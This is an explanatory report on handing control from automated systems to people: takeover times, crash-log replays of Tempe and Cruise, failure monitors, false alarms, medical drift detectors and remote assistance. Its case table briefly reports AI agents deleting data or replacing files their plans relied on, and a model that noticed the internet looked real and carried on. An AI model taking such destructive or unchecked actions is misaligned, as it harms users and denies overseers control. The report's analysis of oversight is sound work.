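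Drivers asked to take over from an automated car can grasp the wheel before they understand why they are needed. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, therefore distinguishes physical readiness from the first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers take longer to make that input in more demanding situations, but the time they need to get physically ready changes little, probably because the movement is close to a reflex.

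A driver who makes a deliberate input may still not have the car under control. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which drivers took 40 seconds to stabilise the vehicle, and another study in which the speed and quality of takeovers appeared to be unrelated. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weakly associated with a safe takeover. Tesla's and Ford's driver monitors checked for these signs.

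A car might instead estimate how well the driver will respond before asking them to take over. Pakdamanian and colleagues trained a neural network on data from the ten seconds before each request, including the driver's eye movements and heart rate. In a simulator, it predicted with 96% accuracy whether the driver would respond, and with 83% accuracy whether the quality of the takeover would fall into the first, second or third of three levels. If the network predicted a poor response, the car could choose a fallback manoeuvre. But if nearly all drivers respond, a program that always predicts a response will also be highly accurate, so it is more useful to measure how many of the failures the network predicts.

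### Failures without a warning

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied automation that fails without an alert, as it did for Tesla's and Ford's drivers, in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty people supervised a simulated car going round a bend at 18 mph. In each trial, the steering began to drift off course, at a rate that varied between trials from barely noticeable to urgent. In half the trials, participants also had to count target letters they heard, a mental task that left their eyes free.

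The drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But when a fault developed more slowly, they used most of the extra time. For each additional second before the car would cross the edge of the lane, they waited about 0.64 seconds longer to take over, so their safety margin grew by only 0.36 seconds. The counting task reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds.

Mole and colleagues then used a statistical model to predict how other drivers would respond. If the car would leave the lane in two seconds, the model predicts that 1.3% of drivers would take over too late, or 4.4% of those doing the counting task. The researchers treat these figures as a lower limit, because their participants looked ahead, met no traffic and expected faults. When they slowed the simulated drivers by one second, about the difference between a first and second takeover in the pooled studies, more than 75% left the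 lane in two examples, a bend on a rural road and one on a motorway. That one-second delay comes mostly from experiments with warnings, so the 75% illustrates how little time drivers have to spare and is not a measured failure rate.

### From simulators to real roads

Only five of the 129 pooled studies used a real car. Drivers can take over more slowly in a simulator than on the road because nobody can get hurt, but they can also be faster because they often practise the same takeover several times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direction of an effect may be the same in real driving even when its size in seconds is not. For example, holding a phone should also delay a real takeover, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds.

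Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the pooled figure, from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. This is poor evidence that ordinary drivers are quicker than they appear in simulators, because the manufacturers' drivers were probably test staff who were already watching the road.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, all using systems they had to supervise throughout. The car's factory-fitted system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips, and openpilot, software that owners can add to their cars, was driving in the rest. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers after excluding those in which the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light.

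In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. Simulator studies that measure response time from a takeover request therefore miss the many cases in which supervising drivers step in on their own judgement.

The danger continued briefly after drivers took control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The drivers did not necessarily make matters worse, because a gap that is already closing will keep closing until the brakes take effect. Either way, a car should keep its collision protection active after handing over control.

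### Surprise in the cockpit

Psychologists distinguish startle, a bodily reaction, from surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what occurs. A surprised pilot has to work out a new explanation for what is happening before choosing the right procedure, and stress makes that harder.

Landman, Groen and colleagues put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice for *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). The pilots knew a stall was coming in one run, but in the other they believed they were about to judge an illusion of motion, and the stall began while they were rating how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle. They followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when surprised, although they had practised stall recoveries earlier in the same session. The rating task also drew their eyes away from the instruments,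 so distraction may account for part of the difference.

Less predictable training seems to help pilots handle surprises. Landman, van Oorschot and van Paassen (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, compared it with more predictable training in a simulator. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 21 airline pilots, split into two groups, each received half an hour of flight training. When later surprised, the pilots with unpredictable training managed throttle and airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018). The experiment had too few pilots to show how large the benefit is, and it cannot show whether the benefit would last until a real emergency years later.

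### Which flying skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well without automation, even though only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they navigated without the flight computer, six of the 16 flew the wrong heading after an abandoned landing, and only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

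The researchers also disabled the warnings for instrument faults and then introduced three faults. When the altimeter was wrong, every pilot remarked on the problem, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters. All five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who compared them.

In the last test, a blocked system made every airspeed reading false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the pilot flying Air France 447, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had between four and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

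Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. The pilots also had to work largely alone, because the copilot carried out instructions but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones they don't know how to automate. An operator who has to step in probably faces an unusual fault, and so needs more skill than usual, but automation has taken away the routine work that kept those skills in practice. The more reliable the system, the less practice its operator gets, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

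Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to fade, but Casner and colleagues found the physical skills largely intact. The two can be reconciled, because Bainbridge was most concerned about fine timing and the 747 test counted only large errors, such as a deviation of more than 10 knots. She also warned that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that their successors would lack those skills. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, and Casner and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for pilots who train differently.

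Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source of information where little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm must watch for rare faults instead, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. Uber's operator in Tempe had a similar recording task.

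When asked about every two minutes what they were thinking, the 747 pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when flying by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also tended to set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that habitual inattention lets diagnostic skills decay, but weaker pilots might also be more inclined to let their minds wander.

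People who review cases that software has declined to decide usually have more time than people who must take over within seconds. A doctor reading a difficult scan, for example, usually has minutes, so takeover times are weak evidence of how accurate such reviews are. Bainbridge's argument about practice still applies, because if the software handles all the routine scans, the doctor will see fewer ordinary cases to compare with the difficult ones.

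### Seconds, information and alarm frequency

Liang and colleagues reviewed driving experiments in which the recommended warning time ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended warning left another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash was traveling at 72 mph, fast enough to cover more than 900 feet in those 8.65 seconds. Its software registered the stopped vehicle from 49 feet away, so no handover could have worked. For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advises building a reliable automatic response or, if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, not building the system.

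Average takeover time is a poor basis for a safe limit, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In one experiment with a 10-second warning, takeover times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. With the 7-second warning that many studies use, a driver who took 6.7 seconds would have only 0.3 seconds left. Very long warnings can also be a problem, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the warning to the driver and the traffic.

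There is less evidence on what a warning should tell people. Indicating the direction of a hazard did not speed up takeovers in the pooled studies, though it might improve what drivers do next. The 747 pilots noticed that something was wrong but often failed to check which instrument to trust, which suggests that a warning should identify the unreliable reading and the ones that still work. Bainbridge adds that automation should not hide a growing fault by compensating for it until control is lost. The operators she describes also needed time to absorb information, and some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

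None of this work establishes how many false alarms people will tolerate. Pakdamanian and colleagues note that frequent alarms can startle drivers and raise their stress, and Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators. But the 18 variables that Zhang and colleagues compared across studies do not include the false alarm rate. Designers would have to measure how people's responses change over weeks of ordinary use, because a more sensitive monitor can prevent fewer accidents. Suppose one monitor detects 90% of dangers but sounds so often that drivers ignore 30% of its genuine alarms. If every driver who responds avoids an accident, the monitor prevents 63% of accidents. A less sensitive monitor that detects 75% of dangers prevents 67.5% if drivers ignore 10% of its genuine alarms.

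## Replays: could the systems' own signals have flagged these failures?

People often need several seconds to take over from an automated system, so an alarm helps only if it sounds early enough. The published logs from Tempe and San Francisco are detailed enough to calculate whether an alarm could have sounded in time. For cars in general and for hospitals, the best evidence comes from replays of recorded data. Some of these replays also measure how often a monitor would sound in ordinary use.

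### Tempe: how late the car could start braking

The car was travelling at up to 44.8 mph (20.0 m/s). Uber's software was limited to 7 m/s² of braking, increasing by at most 5 m/s³, so the shortest possible stop has two stages.

1. Braking builds up for 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. The car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 20.0 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.7 metres.
2. The car brakes at 7 m/s² from the remaining 15.1 m/s, which takes another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres.

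The total stopping distance is 42 metres, which a car at 20.0 m/s covers in 2.1 seconds, so the software had to start braking at least that long before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. In the log, this point is about 2.2 seconds before impact because the car was already slowing slightly for a turn. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had braked immediately, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39.

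A person could brake harder. Police tests on that road measured the car's full braking at 0.92 g. If the brakes take full effect immediately, that stops the car from 44.8 mph in 22 metres, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. The NTSB put the last moment to brake earlier, at about 2 seconds before impact, apparently by subtracting the 2.1 seconds that a braking car takes to stop. But a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in that time, so an attentive operator had up to a second longer than the NTSB estimated.

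The table is calculated as if an alarm had sounded each time the label changed. For the operator, the calculation assumes she braked fully three seconds after the alarm, because she had taken that long to respond to a different alert earlier in the trip.

| Label change (seconds before impact) | Software brakes at once | Software brakes after a one-second check | Operator brakes after three seconds |
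|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 4.2 | Stops | Stops | Barely stops |
| About 3.8 | Stops | Stops | Hits at about 20 mph |
| 2.6 | Stops | Hits at about 27 mph | Too late |
| 1.5 | Hits at about 30 mph | Too late | Too late |
| 1.2 | Hits at about 35 mph | Too late | Too late |

The change at 5.2 seconds before impact would probably make a poor trigger. It came when the lidar picked up an object that the radar had already labelled, which may happen with many new objects. An alarm that waited for a third change would sound less often, but in Tempe it would have sounded about 3.8 seconds before impact. The brakes would still have had enough time to work, but waiting to rule out a false alarm would have used up the time the operator needed.

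An early alarm also allows a milder response. Braking at about 3 m/s², less than half the software's limit, would have stopped the car if it had begun 3.8 seconds before impact. If the alarm were false, the car would drive slowly for a few seconds instead of making an emergency stop.

### Two simulations of the Tempe crash

Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted safety system, which Uber had disabled, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. If the driver did nothing, it would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Braking could start this late because the car only had to slow down enough for the pedestrian to walk clear, so the deadlines calculated above are stricter than necessary.

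The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support for the result. On a closed course, it drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber also ran a simulation with its September 2018 software. This version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake with more than 4 seconds left.

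Volvo's result is more informative because its system was already on sale before the crash. Nobody had designed it with this crash in mind, and drivers evidently tolerated its false alarms, whereas Uber's engineers had had six months to study the crash. Volvo's simulation relied on a second assessment from separate sensors and Uber's on a better prediction by its later software, and neither relied on uncertainty about the label.

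### The Cruise taxi's warning signs

Koopman lists several events before the San Francisco collision that a more cautious design could have treated as warnings. The table gives an estimate of how hard the taxi would have had to brake at each event to stop before the point of impact. The estimate is the square of the taxi's speed divided by twice the remaining distance, and it ignores any delay in the brakes.

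| Seconds before impact | Warning sign | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest a collision | 0.6 |
| 2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | Software loses continuous track of her | 1.9 |
| 1.07 | Nissan brakes hard | 3.6 |
| 0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane | 5.2 |
| 0.41 | Taxi's collision checker predicts an impact | More than 10 |

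The collision checker, the part of the software meant to recognise such an emergency, reacted too late for any car to stop in time. Gentle braking would have been enough in response to the earlier signs, but most of those signs are also common in a city. The paths of people and cars cross at every busy junction, and software loses track of a pedestrian whenever a van passes in front. A neighbouring car hitting a person is extremely rare, so it would make an excellent trigger. The taxi's camera captured a frame of that impact, but the software did not recognise it.

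A combination of signals could be more selective. If the software had slowed the taxi whenever it lost track of a pedestrian close to a car that then braked hard, it would have acted 1.07 seconds before impact, when moderate braking was still enough. We don't know how often that combination occurs harmlessly.

The second part of the accident would have been much easier to flag. Koopman recommends that a taxi wait for remote approval after any collision. This rule could cause false alarms only when the taxi detected a collision, which seldom happens. Unlike the signs before the impact, a detected collision doesn't require fine judgement about thresholds.

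### Monitors tested on recorded driving

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a network could learn to predict another network's mistakes. They divided about 150,000 video sequences from Swiss roads into three equal sets. They used the first to train a model to choose a speed and steering angle, the second to train a predictor of that model's failures, and the third to test both. Training both on the same set would have made the predictor too optimistic, because a driving model makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data.

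The researchers counted a failure when the model's choice differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount at any time in the next two seconds. They then imagined handing the riskiest 10% of driving time to a person. Compared with handing over the same amount at regular intervals, this improved their measure of safety by 52.5% when a failure meant an error of at least 10 degrees or 5 km/h. With limits of 5 degrees and 2 km/h, the improvement was 6.9%.

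The predictor also did better than handing over control when the driving model's own uncertainty, measured by dropout, was highest. A separately trained monitor can therefore predict a system's failures better than the system's own uncertainty estimate does. But these failures were disagreements with a human driver, not crashes. Many occurred at intersections, partly because the model had no information about which way the driver intended to go. Ten per cent of driving time is also six minutes in every hour, and two seconds of notice is less than the average takeover time in the pooled experiments.

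Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, checked whether the parts of a car's software agreed with one another. One test might compare the obstacles found by the lidar with those found by the camera. Their monitor combined many such tests to infer which part had failed. The number of simultaneous faults it can identify depends on how much the parts duplicate each other's work. In realistic scenarios in a driving simulator running Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, the monitor gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident, and it usually took less than five milliseconds to run.

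This approach seems well suited to cases like Tempe, where radar and lidar disagreed about what the object was. But the researchers chose which failures to recreate, and simulated traffic may contain fewer of the harmless sensor disagreements that would trigger such a monitor on a real road.

Newer studies on recorded driving include the false alarm rates missing from these results, and their findings are discouraging. *BATON* (2026) tested models that predict when a driver will take over from a driver-assistance system. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted 28% of takeovers. Its typical warning came three seconds before the takeover, the earliest the test allowed.

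*BATON* also recovered a deployed system's own estimates of the probability that it would disengage. The driving model in openpilot, the add-on software, produces these estimates continually. On a precision measure where guessing would score 0.122, they scored 0.293, while a simple model trained for the task scored 0.771. Openpilot's estimates were better than guessing but would have made a poor alarm, though the comparison covers only 26 routes, five of them in the test set.

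Wang and Zhou trained an alarm on their clips of real takeovers. It caught 102 of 308 takeovers (33%) and sounded in 2.3% of the stretches of ordinary driving. Half of its correct warnings came a second or less before the takeover. A looser setting caught 57% but sounded in 10% of the ordinary stretches. Drivers take over for many reasons, so some of the takeovers it missed may not have involved an automation failure.

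*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares the paths that four programs planned directly from a car's sensor data with the recorded positions of other road users. The best monitor tested detected between 34% and 54% of the predicted collisions, depending on the program, with one false alarm every two minutes. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The planned paths led to a new predicted collision every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than any deployed car crashes. The test used only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure detection at a tolerable rate, such as one false alarm per hour.

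### One danger in 100,000 moments

If dangers are rarer than in the earlier example, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even with a much more accurate monitor. Suppose one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 moments, it will raise on average 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones, or about 105 false alarms for every true one. If a moment lasts one second, the driver hears a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a true one about every 29 hours.

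Better detection barely reduces the ratio of false alarms to true ones. Even a monitor that caught every danger would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would bring the ratio down to about 10 to 1.

Engineers can also require two alarms in a row, which adds a one-second delay. If the two were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to one in a million, and true alarms would outnumber false ones by nine to one. But whatever triggers a false alarm usually stays in view. If half the false alarms persist into the next second, about 55 false alarms remain for each true one.

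Fewer than 1% of the alarms in the original example are true. Under the rule for calling a human, responding is worthwhile only if missing a danger is more than about 106 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Sounding a quiet tone or slowing slightly might be worthwhile when a life is at stake, but emergency braking on a busy road might not.

If an alarm based on changing labels had sounded falsely once each time Uber's fleet drove the Tempe loop, it would have sounded about 50,000 times before the one crash. An alarm with that many false positives would be a poor reason to brake hard, but possibly an acceptable reason to slow down near an object the software could not identify.

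### Would drift detectors have caught the pandemic?

A hospital's drift detector compares a group of recent cases with an earlier group and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It therefore can't raise an alarm until enough new cases have arrived.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* replayed the start of the pandemic on 239,235 chest X-rays from three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada. The detector examined both the images and the diagnostic model's outputs. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the diagnostic model's AUC stayed stable. Part of the delay came from the design, which compared samples of 500 images from separate 30-day blocks. When fewer patients came in at the start of the pandemic, the researchers widened the blocks until they had enough images.

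A further test artificially raised the proportion of male patients. The detector registered a 40% increase with samples of 4,000 images, but missed even a 50% increase with samples of 500. The three sites together produced about 4,000 usable images a month, so a small clinic might need most of a year to collect that many. Sensitivity also varied by age. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered the detector, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65, the group most vulnerable to COVID-19.

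*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The study's detector found no shift when it compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, because averaging over the longer period hid a large but brief change. A version that examined the latest 14 days, updated daily, found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

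The same detector flagged a shift when a model trained in community hospitals moved to academic ones, but not when a model moved in the opposite direction. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, after which the model ranked patients with respiratory disease less accurately. It did not react when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive test for heart damage. That may have been correct, because the detector monitored the model's outputs and should flag a new test only if the test changes the predictions.

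Neither study reports how many false alarms its detector would raise in a year of routine use, but their significance thresholds allow a rough estimate. At the X-ray study's threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so a hospital running 12 independent monthly tests would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The Toronto team preferred a 1% threshold, which in daily testing would give three or four false alarms a year, probably bunched together because each 14-day window overlaps the next.

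Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated changes in a collection of 130,486 retinal images. The false alarm rates of all three of their detectors stayed close to the chosen level. Their best detector needed about 150 images from each period to detect an influx of unusually poor-quality images, and 1,000 to detect a shift towards the poorer or better images already in the collection. It needed more than 30,000 training images to detect a change in the proportion of men and women, and even then it detected the change only 79% of the time.

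These rates apply when conditions haven't changed, which is never true in a real hospital. Winter patients differ from summer patients, for example, and a detector that flags the difference is statistically correct but gives staff no reason to distrust the model. A more sensitive detector will raise more of these harmless alarms.

Simple checks can work much faster when the change is abrupt. Suppose a quarter of intensive-care patients have a diabetes code that a sepsis model recognises, and a monitor raises an alarm after 30 patients in a row without one. The Boston hospital in the study of diagnosis codes had about 11 intensive-care patients a day, so the alarm would have sounded within three days of the coding change if staff entered codes promptly. Chance alone would trigger a false alarm about once every five years. The check needs no machine learning, and a hospital could use it for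 any common diagnosis without knowing that a coding change was coming.

### Hindsight and thresholds chosen after the fact

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. In a replay, it can influence which signal, threshold and case an investigator chooses. Suppose the investigator examines 20 quantities from a crash log, and each has a 10% chance of behaving oddly in the final seconds for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least one will look like a missed warning is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

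The three-change rule for Tempe has this weakness because it was derived from the log of the crash it is supposed to prevent. The combined signal for the Cruise taxi has the same weakness. Before either crash, an engineer would have had hundreds of other possible warning signals to choose from and no reason to prefer these two.

Knowing the date of a change causes a similar problem. A detector that raises one false alarm a month on average has a 63% chance of raising at least one in any given month, including April 2020. An alarm in that month is therefore convincing only if the detector was quiet in most others. The Toronto researchers also appear to have chosen their retraining settings by comparing results over the same 18 months that included the pandemic, which a hospital in 2019 could not have done. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of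 about 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, acknowledges that nobody could foresee how far the data would change, so adjusting for the change was possible only in retrospect.

A fairer replay sets the signal and threshold using ordinary data, then tests them on failures that were not used to choose them. Wang and Zhou did this by setting thresholds on one group of recordings and testing them on another, and Hecker and colleagues kept a separate test set. Their results are a better guide to how a monitor would perform in use than a reconstruction of a single accident, though they look less impressive.

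A replay can also make a failure look harder to detect than it was if the log recorded the system's labels but not its scores, which may have been the most useful signal.

### Sorting the cases

In the table below, "computed but unused" means that the system produced a relevant signal but did not act on it adequately. An alarm based on that signal may not have been practical. Only the Tempe and Cruise logs let us check even the timing, and neither gives a false alarm rate. "Visible but unmonitored" means that the system or its operators already had data containing the information, but nothing was checking for it.

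Some cases could go in two places in the table. Michigan's surge of sepsis alerts in 2020, for example, was easy to count, but nobody could tell from the count what caused it. The table places each case by what someone would have needed in order to recognise that the system's output was wrong.

| Verdict | Case | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computed but unused | Uber, Tempe | Labels kept changing, but no alarm depended on them |
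| Computed but unused | Cruise, San Francisco | Taxi registered an impact, then moved without approval |
| Computed but unused | Waymo, flooded road | Car detected the water but only slowed down |
| Computed but unused | Thule, 1960 | Computers predicted no impacts, but the alarm stayed at its highest level |
| Computed but unused | Claude Mythos 5, security test | Model wrote that the internet looked real, then continued |
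| Visible but unmonitored | Sepsis replicas, new diagnosis codes | Common diagnoses would have almost vanished from the inputs |
| Visible but unmonitored | Cancer model, Pennsylvania | More patients had no laboratory tests on record |
| Visible but unmonitored | Boeing 737 MAX | MCAS did not compare the two angle-of-attack sensors |
| Visible but unmonitored | Course platform deletion | Agent had replaced the file that its plan relied on |
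| Not visible in the inputs | EuroSCORE, heart surgery | Patients with the same recorded characteristics became less likely to die |
| Not visible in the inputs | Sepsis alerts, Michigan, 2020 | The same fever could have a different cause |
| Flagged, but handover failed | Air France 447 | Computers rejected the false speeds, but the crew did not recover |
| Flagged, but handover failed | Early Claude Opus 4.6, security test | Model tried to abort, but the command reached nobody |
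| Cannot be told from public records | Tesla, Williston, Delray Beach and poor-visibility crashes | No public confidence scores or complete detection logs |
| Cannot be told from public records | Ford, Philadelphia and San Antonio | Two seconds of scores from one car and none from the other |
| Cannot be told from public records | Waymo, school buses and closed lanes | Filings omit confidence scores and successful encounters |
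| Cannot be told from public records | Oko, 1983, and Patriot, 2003 | No public log of what the software calculated |
| Cannot be told from public records | PocketOS deletion | Agent explained itself only afterwards |
| Cannot be told from public records | Zillow | Algorithm's original prices are not public |

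## Operating records of systems that do call for help

The replays tested alarms that nobody had installed at the time. Some systems in daily use already stop or ask for help. Their records give some idea of how often they detect their own problems and what happens when they do. California has collected such records from self-driving test cars since 2014.

### Who ends automated driving in tests

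Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every disengagement, meaning any time a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Each report identifies who began the disengagement. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) contains an analysis of the reports for 2022 and 2023. The earlier figure comes from *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020).

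| Period | Disengagements | Begun by the system | Begun by a person | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018, filtered | 5,731 | – | – | 75% |
| 2022 | 8,216 | 937 | 7,279 | 89% |
| 2023 | 6,562 | 1,087 | 5,495 | 84% |

Over 2022 and 2023 together, drivers began 86% of disengagements. (The two counts for 2023 add up to 20 more than the published total, too few to affect the result.)

Boggs and colleagues started with 159,840 disengagements and kept less than 4% of them. They dropped about 147,000 reports from two companies that had described every driver takeover in the same words. They also dropped cases in which the car had left its operational design domain. This is one of the easier problems for a car to detect. Uber's test car, for example, detected that it was about to leave the mapped area. Excluding these cases may therefore understate how often systems stop by themselves.

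The share of disengagements begun by the car also varies between companies and periods. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), the car began about half of the disengagements in a sample from Waymo covering 2014 to 2016. The California DMV's most recent announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 but does not break disengagements down by who began them.

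### Why 14% is not a detection rate

A system's detection rate is the share of problems it would catch if nobody stepped in first. Drivers may step in before the system would have caught a problem, so systems with very different detection rates can have the same share of disengagements begun by drivers. If that share is 86%, it doesn't follow that the cars detect only 14% of their own problems.

Suppose one system would recognise 90 out of 100 problems, but its drivers act first in 80 of the 100. In the other 20, the system calls for help 18 times and misses the problem twice, so the driver takes over. The drivers also take over 30 times when nothing is wrong, which means they begin 112 of 130 disengagements, or 86%. If a second system recognises only 14 out of 100 problems and its drivers never act early or needlessly, they also begin 86% of disengagements.

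Test drivers take over early. According to Khan and colleagues, companies told them to disengage if they had any doubt. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Once a driver has taken over, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Waymo estimates this by simulation and does not report a takeover if the simulation shows that nothing bad would have happened.

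Other companies use their own definitions, and one company can dominate the total. Apple filed about 73% of the 2022 reports. The share of the other companies' disengagements that their systems began could be anywhere from zero, if all the system-initiated disengagements were Apple's, to 42%, if none were.

Khan and colleagues also summarise an analysis of more than 2,500 reports from 2021, which found that the system had triggered 8% of disengagements correctly and without any hazard. This comes closer to counting successful calls for help, but it is still a share of disengagements, and we don't know how many problems the systems missed.

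Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, criticised the self-driving company Nuro because its cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers could explain the drop.

### How a driverless taxi asks for help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a driverless taxi starts each request for help, an agent at a remote centre gives information or advice, and the car's software decides whether to use it. The software steers and brakes throughout. Agents do not monitor the cars continuously, so this form of help depends almost entirely on the car requesting it, and a car whose software is confident but wrong will not send a request.

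In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A specialised team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only that team could move a stopped car.

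In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) says that its driverless trucks also request advice about situations such as an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that its agents can suggest or approve behaviour that is not pre-approved, but that the vehicle must still validate it.

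Letting the car reject advice should limit the harm from an agent's mistakes, but the car judges the advice with the same software whose low confidence triggered the call for help. Senator Markey's office reports that every company claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice, and that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

Waymo puts the typical one-way delay between car and agent at 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures cover only signal travel time. A car also has to wait for an agent to become free, look at the scene and decide.

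### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights on major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some added to the congestion while they waited.

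Police officers were directing traffic at intersections, and the city advised residents to stay home. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Unlike most of the systems in the earlier cases, the cars detected an unfamiliar condition and called for human help, but the people who received the calls could not answer them all in time. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, told Fortune (2025) that the failure looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

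Waymo's statement does not specify how many requests the cars made, how many cars stalled, how long they waited or how many of the 7,000 crossings needed a human answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut disrupted mobile networks, so some requests may never have reached an agent. Extra staff would shorten the queue only for requests that got through.

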